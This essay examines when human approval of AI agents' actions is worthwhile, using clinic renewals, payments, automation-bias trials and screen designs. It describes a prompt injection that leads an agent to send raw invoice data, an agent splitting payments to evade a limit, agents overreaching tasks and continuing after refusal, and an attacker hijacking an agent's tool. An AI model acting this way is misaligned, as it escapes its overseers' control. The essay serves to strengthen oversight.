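The scale rates an agent as a whole, but the clinic's agent needs different levels for reminders and blood thinners. It also has no level for a doctor who reads yesterday's renewals and cancels one, because this doctor does more than observe but doesn't approve orders in advance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the clinic's needs. Its levels include proposing actions, acting after approval, acting within bounds, and passing some authority to other agents. But it also lacks a separate level for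 review after action.

Neither scale settles which level a prescription should have. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026), written by staff in the research and pharmacy departments of a hospital in San José, Costa Rica, proposes that human review increase with an action's severity, irreversibility and monitoring needs. An AI system could summarise a patient's medicines, spot a missing blood test or draft a leaflet with relatively light controls. A pharmacist and a prescriber would both have to agree to start or stop a drug, change a dose, choose an antibiotic or substitute one treatment for another. The paper lists anticoagulants, insulin, opioids, chemotherapy and children's doses among the areas where an AI should never start, stop or substantially change treatment by itself.

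They base their case on problems that tests leave out. An order can follow the guideline and still be unsafe for a particular patient, or the pharmacy may not stock the drug. MIRA, an agent that prescribed medicines in a simulated health record, had encouraging safety results, but it filled in the route (by mouth or by injection, for instance) less accurately than any other field. They argue that a small weakness like this could matter once an agent writes thousands of orders in busy hospitals with incomplete records.

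The argument against requiring approval is that it may harm patients, who could run out of tablets while waiting for two professionals to sign. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues themselves warn that checking AI recommendations could overload pharmacists, and that a human check can become a formality. They call their framework a proposal that nobody has yet validated in practice, and they ask for local trials before any use. But they don't say what result would allow a hospital to drop the approval.

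In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) argues instead that a system's autonomy should depend on evidence, starting with narrow uses such as renewals for stable patients. Of the 348 people who answered Mesko's online poll, 36% thought the US drug regulator would never allow AI to prescribe without human intervention, and 34% expected it to allow this within two to five years.

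The pharmacy framework is the better guide today for starting drugs and changing doses, because those decisions depend most on information that may be missing from the record. It is less convincing for renewing a low-risk drug unchanged. The framework doesn't require two signatures for a renewal, though a pharmacist would still have to review it, and such renewals often get little attention in ordinary practice. For these renewals, a clinic needs a way to tell when a person's approval is useful.

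### When approval is worth its cost

The comparison uses four numbers: the chance *p* that an action is wrong, the share *s* of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, the loss *L* from a wrong action, and the cost *c* of reviewing one action, including the delay.

Without approval, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. With approval, the reviewer still misses some errors, so the average loss is *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. Approval is therefore worthwhile when

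*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the clinic's agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $2. Reviewing a $40 refund saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $40 = $0.56, which is less than the review costs, so the refund should run without approval. Reviewing a $5,000 payment saves an average of $70, so that payment should still require approval. The saving equals the cost of review at about $143 ($2 ÷ 0.014).

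*L* is the loss that remains after ordinary correction. If the clinic usually recovers half of a mistaken $200 refund, *L* is $100, and even that refund falls below the break-even point. *c* includes the reviewer's wages, a missed discount for early payment, a patient's wait, and the trouble caused when a reviewer rejects a correct action.

Reviewing every action can be worse than reviewing only a few. On a day with 100 refunds of $40 and one payment of $5,000, reviewing all 101 actions costs $202 and saves $126. Reviewing only the payment costs $2 and saves $70. The difference is probably larger in practice, because a person who has just approved 100 requests may not read the next one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue". If fatigue cut *s* from 0.7 to 0.1, the break-even point would rise to $1,000. The next section covers the evidence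 on how much reviewers catch.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic makes the related argument that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers supervise them less, but the arithmetic supports its argument where the actions are small and the errors are unrelated to one another.

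### Where the cost rule fails

The rule compares averages, so it is a poor guide when a single rare loss could be ruinous. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year, has $300,000 in the bank, and faces a 1 in 200,000 chance on each payment of an error that empties the account. Approval saves about $1.05 per payment and costs $2, so the rule favors dropping it. But without approval, the company has about a 5% chance each year of losing everything. Approval would reduce this to 1.5% for a net cost of about $9,500 a year, which many owners would pay. They could do better by requiring approval only for payments above $20,000. If there are 100 of these a year, reviewing them costs $200.

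For medical harm, *p* may also be impossible to know. A clinic that has seen no fatal errors in 1,000 renewals can't tell whether the rate is one in 2,000 or one in two million, and a person's approval is worth a thousand times as much at the first rate as at the second.

The rule also gives the wrong answer when whoever applies it doesn't bear the loss. Suppose 1% of a company's prescription renewals are wrong, a doctor would catch half of these, and each check costs $5. If a wrong renewal costs the company $500 on average in refunds and claims, each check saves it $2.50, less than the check costs, so the company has a reason to stop checking. If the same error costs the patient $20,000 in hospital bills and lost income, each check is worth about $100. The right *L* therefore includes everyone's losses, and the right *c* includes the harm that checking does to others. For example, an insurer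 that takes four weeks to approve a scan may save itself money while the patient waits in pain.

A third problem comes from small errors that share a cause. The clinic's agent normally pays about 50 refunds of $40 a day and gets one of them wrong, a loss the clinic accepts. Then somebody posts a message online that reliably gets the agent to pay. Over a weekend 3,000 people send it, and the clinic loses $120,000. Requiring approval would have been worthwhile that weekend, because *p* had risen from 2% to nearly 100%, but the clinic had calculated its rule with the old figure. A daily limit of $4,000 on all refunds together, twice the usual total, would have kept the weekend's loss to $8,000.

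A total limit also stops an agent from avoiding the threshold by splitting a payment. An agent that may pay up to $143 without approval could settle a $5,000 bill in 40 payments of $125. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, if its earlier attempts at larger payments had failed.

### What evidence justifies removing approval

To use the rule, the clinic needs an estimate of *p* for its own work. The safest way to get one is to run the agent without letting its actions take effect. Suppose that over two months the agent reads 400 real invoices and records what it would have paid, while a clerk pays them as usual. The two disagree on 12, and a review finds that the agent was wrong on eight and the clerk on four. The agent's error rate is at least 2% (8 ÷ 400). It may be higher, because the agent and the clerk could have made the same mistake on some of the other 388, so someone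 should check a sample of those too.

This kind of trial can't show how people would react to the agent. For example, fraudsters won't try to deceive a system that pays nobody. It is also awkward for an agent that interviews patients, because they would have to answer the same questions twice. The next step is a *staged release*, in which the agent acts for real on a small scale and is given more independence as its record grows. The clinic might begin by having a person approve every payment, then let the agent pay bills under $100 from long-standing suppliers with a same-day review, and raise the limit later.

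IMDA suggests limiting the users, tools and systems at each stage. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did this with coding agents from October 2025. At first, only its own staff could use them, on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging in the meantime and is now extending access to other agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that an organisation should be ready to take autonomy away after failures. Writing down the triggers beforehand helps, because by the time of a failure people will have got used to the savings.

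A long run without harm is reassuring, but it proves less than it may seem to. If serious harm follows a share *r* of all actions, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 1.2% and *n* = 250, this comes to about 5%. A clean record of 250 cases therefore rules out rates above 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases without an event, the highest rate still compatible with the record is about 3 ÷ *n*.

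| Cases without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms in 10,000 further cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But to rule out a serious harm rate above 1 in 10,000 renewals, a clinic needs about 30,000 renewals with no serious harm, far more than most trials provide.

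The first two rows match the ends of the first two phases in the Utah agreement. A perfect record over all 1,250 cases would overstate what is known about the AI alone. In the first 250, a doctor could stop a bad order before it reached the pharmacy, so an absence of harm would show that the AI and the doctor are safe together. Only the next 1,000 cases test the AI on orders that nobody approved first, and a perfect record over those would give a limit of 0.3%. For the first phase, it is more useful to count the orders that doctors stopped and those they should have stopped but didn't.

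The calculation also assumes that the company learns of every harm. If it learns of only half, the plausible rates double, to 2.4% after 250 cases and 0.48% after 1,250.

A regulator must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A serious harm rate of 0.24% might improve on ordinary care for one drug and be alarming for another. Mesko therefore asks for studies that follow patients forward in time and show outcomes at least as good as under established practice. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would also measure treatment delays and pharmacists' workload. These would show whether removing approval helped anyone, which can't be learned from a count of harms alone.

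### Why a new model or a longer drug list weakens the evidence

A clean record applies only to the system that produced it, so if the company replaces the underlying model after 1,250 renewals, it has no record for the new one. The new model may be better on average and still make a mistake the old one never made, such as treating "stopped last month" as a current prescription. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's model, tools or surroundings change. The developer would then have to renew it, though renewal could be faster for a minor change. IMDA likewise suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model.

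Starting over after every update would be expensive, and companies might delay useful improvements to avoid it. A cheaper first step is to run the new model on the 1,250 stored cases without letting it act. If it changes 3% of the decisions, reviewers have about 38 cases to examine. This works well for invoices, because both models read the same document, but less well for interviews, because the new model might have asked a patient different questions and received different answers. After this test, the company could return to approval in advance for a few hundred cases.

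Adding drugs to the list weakens the evidence in a different way, because a record built on blood-pressure tablets reveals little about a blood thinner, which harms people in other ways and depends on other facts. Even for the original list, the evidence is weaker than the total suggests, since 1,250 renewals spread evenly over about 190 drugs come to fewer than seven for each. After seven clean cases of one drug, a serious harm rate as high as 35% would still be compatible with that drug's record alone. Evidence from similar drugs and decades of medical use makes a rate that high implausible, but it doesn't show whether the AI asks the right questions about the drug.

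Counting by drug class is a reasonable compromise, and Utah's reported limit of 250 reviews per class seems to follow this reasoning. That would give each class an upper bound of 1.2%. Pooling nine classes would give 2,250 cases and an upper bound of 0.13%, but that figure wouldn't be reliable for a class that was riskier than the others.

### Limits that the model can't override

A clinic could write "never pay more than $500 without approval" in the agent's instructions. A language model will usually follow this, but it may lose track of the instruction in a long task, or a cleverly worded invoice may lead it to make an exception. If the payment system blocks unapproved payments above $500, the limit holds whatever the model does. For riskier actions, IMDA recommends fixed controls like this rather than instructions. It accepts that some risks, such as harmful language, are too varied for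 fixed rules and need another model to detect them.

The first of these limits is to give the agent only the permissions it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. If the agent had only been able to propose payments, the same attack would have produced a list of suspicious proposals. Permissions also need regular review. In this example, the company had checked them only when it installed the agent.

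Spending caps limit the damage when an agent makes an error that its permissions allow. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. IMDA reports that before each run, the head of human resources signs a credential that caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential does not allow. The agent has access only to reference codes, not to names, salaries or bank details.

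Suppose base salaries total $400,000 and the ceiling is 5% above that, or $420,000. If someone enters a $5,000 salary as $50,000, the total rises to $445,000 and the transfer stops. If they enter it as $15,000, the total is $410,000 and the transfer goes through. The ceiling limits a month's excess to $20,000 but doesn't ensure that each payment is correct, so the company still needs a check on any salary that differs sharply from the month before.

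For prescriptions, the equivalent is a fixed drug list. According to Mesko, the Utah acne pilot uses a set list of topical treatments and excludes oral medicines. Such a list is most reliable when the ordering software rejects every other drug code. For renewals, the software could also copy the drug and dose from the previous prescription and give the agent no field for changing them. This would prevent the agent from changing a 10 mg dose to 40 mg, but not from renewing a drug it should have stopped.

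Escalation rules cover cases that fall within the limits but still need a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple version in which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The irreversibility condition is too broad for the clinic. Nobody can unsend a text message, so a person would have to approve every reminder. It makes more sense to consider irreversibility and severity together, as the clinic's table does.

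The first condition has a different weakness, because it depends on the agent's own estimate. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents that use the web, relies even more on a model's judgement. It asks a language model whether each proposed action is irreversible or harmful enough to need approval, and instructs the model to require approval when unsure. This handles situations that no designer foresaw, but it conflicts with the Australian advice, since a model that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether somebody should check it.

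Fixed rules and the model's judgment can work together if the model may require extra approvals but never waive those the rules require. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy works roughly this way, according to IMDA. Users decide which commands may run freely, but the system still asks for approval if a permitted command looks suspicious. In the clinic, fixed rules would send every payment above $143 to a person, and the agent could also refer a $90 bill that looked odd.

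*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either keep searching or interrupt a busy person to ask. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty the model assigns to an interruption. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A clinic that makes its doctors hard to reach should therefore expect an agent tuned to save their time to search longer before asking. That delay may be acceptable for a missing invoice number, but the agent should refer a patient's chest pain to a person immediately, however disruptive the interruption.

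The clinic must also decide what happens when no approver responds. IMDA recommends that the software refuse the action by default. Refusing is nearly always right for a payment, because a supplier can wait until Monday, but it can be wrong for a medicine. Some blood-pressure drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and a patient who asks for a renewal on Friday evening may have two tablets left. The clinic could pay for a doctor on call, or refer the patient to a pharmacist, who in states such as Utah can supply enough for the weekend under emergency rules.

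## What human approval catches and what it misses

The clinic in the previous section assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of wrong actions. In one 2026 experiment, people approving an agent's requests stopped only 14% of the dangerous ones. In another, reviewers with a well-designed screen and only 12 requests to judge stopped 76%. A clinic that hasn't measured the share its own reviewers catch can't know whether its approvals are worth the cost.

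### What a reviewer needs

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs evidence of it, time to look, the skill to recognise it and the authority to refuse, and must not be worse off for refusing. Suppose an AI system interviews a 74-year-old man before renewing his blood-pressure tablets. He says he nearly fell getting out of bed last week, but blames his age. The system writes "blood pressure controlled, no side effects, renewal appropriate". A physician who sees only this summary must then approve or refuse the renewal.

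Dizziness on standing can mean that the dose is too high, but this physician's screen doesn't show that symptom, so even a careful doctor with plenty of time would approve. The system could show the transcript and link each line of the summary to the patient's own words.

A physician who reviews 400 renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a three-line summary but not the transcript of a long interview.

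The physician has the medical skill for this case, which a clerk would lack. Reviewing also takes some knowledge of how the software goes wrong. A doctor who knew that it tends to leave out symptoms the patient explains away would look for those symptoms.

A reviewer has authority over an order if refusing it stops it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. Similarly, if a reviewer in a clinic refuses a 90-day prescription renewal, the system might request a 30-day one instead.

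Even a small penalty for refusing can matter. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and a phone call, a busy doctor has a reason to approve doubtful cases. So does a doctor whose employer ranks reviewers by speed.

Physicians seem to handle AI output better when they have their own source of evidence. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could tell from physicians' notes which patients had used it only slightly better than chance. They take this as evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it could also mean that the physicians hardly used its material. Either way, these physicians met the patients themselves, whereas the physician with the three-line summary has nothing to compare it with.

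### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Even reviewers who have the evidence may not use it. *Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed the bias to limited attention and found that people skip their own checks most when they have a lot else to think about.

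*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

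Language models write fluently, which might make their advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's real recommendations. The other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

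Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points, twice the average. The physicians did not have to read or follow the advice. About 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

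The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests they might have. Correct AI advice made participants much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved without help. The same review reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check.

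Senior reviewers are less prone to automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of this bias were about a tenth as high at the higher level of training. An effect this large in so small a sample is probably an overestimate, but it is in the same direction as the result of the mammogram experiment.

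All these researchers planted far more errors than a good system makes. Frequent errors might make reviewers more alert, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

### When the AI does better alone

Adding a doctor to an AI system can make the result worse. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access made no significant difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, and it also scored higher than those who could consult it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial on treatment decisions, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

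This happens when doctors overturn more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor reviews them, corrects four of the ten mistakes and changes eight right answers to wrong ones. The pair gets 86 right (90 + 4 − 8), even though the doctor caught 40% of the errors.

Better software narrows the gap between the AI alone and clinicians using it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. Seventy US clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI analysed the case first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

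These results don't justify removing doctors from prescription approvals, because the cases were written descriptions that gave the AI and the doctor the same facts. In practice a reviewer may have information the AI lacks, such as a laboratory result or a phone call from the patient's daughter. The trials do weaken the case for a reviewer who has only the information the AI has and is less skilled at interpreting it.

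Doctors working with AI do better than doctors alone in many settings, and the harm from wrong advice can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without a model's prediction. With the prediction, accuracy improved more often than it fell, and it fell in only 0.6% of observations. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those (10%) the pathologist adopted its mistake and did worse as a result, a far smaller share than in the mammogram experiment. One likely reason is that the model was seldom wrong about cases the pathologists found easy.

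### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most figures on how often people approve agents' actions come from programming, where an agent may ask permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are safe. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%.

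A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session the software replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main cause. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a company's database. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

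People also miss problems because approval prompts are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

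People also approve differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

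That strategy suits code better than prescriptions or payments, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version, while a pharmacy or bank may act before anyone steps in. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions, but also refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

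It is hard to treat the 59.6% as the rate at which people catch mistakes, because some may have welcomed the extra actions. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose a physician reviews 400 renewals a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the physician catches 60% of the wrong ones. On average, the physician stops 4.8 of the eight wrong renewals each day and signs the other 3.2, which adds up to 800 signed in error over 250 working days. A patient or pharmacist who sees the signature may reasonably assume that somebody examined the case.

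The 60% could easily change. The other rates in this table are invented to show how much that would matter.

| Situation | Wrong per day | Share caught | Caught | Signed although wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| The physician approves 20 at a time | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| The physician tires, and the share falls from 60% to 30% over the day | 8 | 45% on average | 3.6 | 4.4 |
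| The AI improves and the physician stays alert | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| The AI improves and the physician relaxes | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Batching approvals saves clicks, but the physician then opens only the cases that look odd in the list and can overlook a renewal with a missing blood test, because it looks like all the others.

In the last row, the AI makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the number that get through falls only by half. The physician now stops one wrong renewal every two and a half days and has little reason to expect the next one. At $2 per review, approval is worthwhile at the starting figures if a wrong renewal costs at least $167 ($2 ÷ 0.012), but in the last row only if it costs at least $2,000 ($2 ÷ 0.001). Approval would still be worthwhile for a drug that can cause a serious bleed.

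Reviewers also refuse correct actions. Yan's participants refused 6% of required actions. If the physician refused the 392 correct renewals at the same rate, about 24 patients a day would wait for tablets they should have had. Only 4.8 of roughly 28 refusals would be justified. A doctor who hears that five out of six refusals were unnecessary will probably refuse fewer renewals, and may then miss more real mistakes.

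The workload rules out some kinds of review. Clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each case, and at that rate 400 cases would take more than 70 hours.

### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. People then have to watch the system and take over when it fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult cases, but they get less practice at the ordinary work that would have prepared them. People are also poorly suited to watching, because their attention drifts when almost nothing happens.

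Physicians who handle prescription renewals themselves learn what a normal answer sounds like and how patients describe side effects. Once software handles the simple requests, they see only those with conflicting records or unusual symptoms. A new doctor might start with these cases and never see the simple ones.

Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight". Today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread, but their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do. If seniority protects against automation bias, as the breast-imaging studies suggest, this loss of skill (*deskilling*) would also make reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice.

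Some direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

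The evidence on trainees is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that structured help from a language model can improve trainees' immediate performance but may also reduce how often they form their own hypotheses. Many of the warnings it cites come from opinion papers and surveys. No trial appears to have followed doctors for years to see whether approving an agent's work makes them worse at doing that work themselves.

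Losing a skill is dangerous when the clinic still relies on that skill as its safeguard. Otherwise the loss may be harmless, because few people need a skill that a machine performs reliably. Clinics can guard against the dangerous kind of loss by having every reviewer handle some renewals from start to finish without AI.

### Delegated work and retained responsibility

Clinicians expect that agents will give them more to check and that they will still be responsible. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. "So I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me,'" one physician said. A nurse pointed out that a harmed patient will come to the staff, whoever made the decision.

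The researchers call the extra checking and correcting "second-order workload". One nurse worried about never being fully finished, because an agent would keep working after a shift ended and might need someone to intervene. The nurse also described how automation bias could develop: "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works."

These are mostly expectations, since few of the interviewees had experience with agents and the researchers had briefed everyone on what agentic AI is. The interviewees also volunteered, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues. But their concern fits the physician with 400 renewals well. That physician is accountable for every signature and has only 72 seconds to review each renewal. Who is legally responsible is a separate question that the signature doesn't settle.

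### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers the evidence they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

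Each participant used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
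| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fourth screen quoted the user's instruction, showed exactly what the agent was about to send, and included one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It drew these facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and linked each part to the recorded events behind it.

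Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it seems to have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance (an adjusted 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse). When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of these screens. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious.

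For the man who nearly fell, a similar screen would show the dose, the pharmacy record, his own words about the incident and a note that no recent blood-pressure reading was available. 400 such reviews would take 3.7 hours at 33 seconds each, but a medical case would probably take longer to review than an invoice.

Showing published sources is riskier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

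When the AI was wrong and the physician had first given the right answer, physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have been persuaded first and then judged the sources generously. A citation can also be accurate but not apply to the patient. For example, a guideline that recommends a drug for high blood pressure doesn't show that the drug is safe for a man who nearly fell.

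Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians did no better overall when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, an order that should prevent them from anchoring on it. They scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That difference could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI's. When the AI had received their answers, its list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. The software could avoid this by recording the AI's answer before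 giving it the clinician's.

The AI was usually right in this trial, so seeing its answer early helped. The trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how well judging first protects against bad advice. In the dermatology study, the physicians all recorded their own answer first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the protection is incomplete. Judging first also takes nearly as long as doing the work, so a clinic would have time for it only on a few serious decisions.

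Warnings about doubtful answers did better in a direct test. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the amount by which flawed advice lowered scores in the Pakistani trial, although the two trials aren't directly comparable. If the other models miss an error, the physician sees a green light on a wrong answer, which could be as misleading as a supportive citation.

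Planted test cases measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The clinic could insert four invented renewals with known errors into each day's 400 and use software to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. After 25 days it would have 100 results. If the physician caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The Anthropic experiment shows that such a test can reveal a serious problem, but not that testing makes reviewers more careful. Testing might have that effect, because the physician would see six errors a day instead of only the two real ones. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the physician will learn to recognise the tests.

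The remaining option is to ask for fewer reviews so that each gets more attention. Yan tested a version of this in which a model passed 8 of the 18 actions without asking and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants had about 12 seconds for each prompt instead of 8, but they stopped only 53.9% of the seven, no more than the group asked to approve every action. Another group wrote its own rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me". It saw about 11 prompts and stopped even fewer of the seven. An 18-action session may be too short to show the main benefit of fewer prompts, which is less fatigue.

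Suppose software could pick out the riskiest 100 of the physician's 400 renewals, and those 100 contained 6.5 of the day's eight errors. The other 300 would go out unreviewed with 1.5 errors. If the physician still caught 60% of the errors in the renewals under review, 2.6 would get through, for a total of 4.1, which is worse than the 3.2 under full review. To do better than full review, the physician would have to catch at least 74% of the errors in those 100. Each would get nearly five minutes instead of 72 seconds, but the extra time would help only if the screen also showed what the patient had said.

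## Finding and undoing wrong actions

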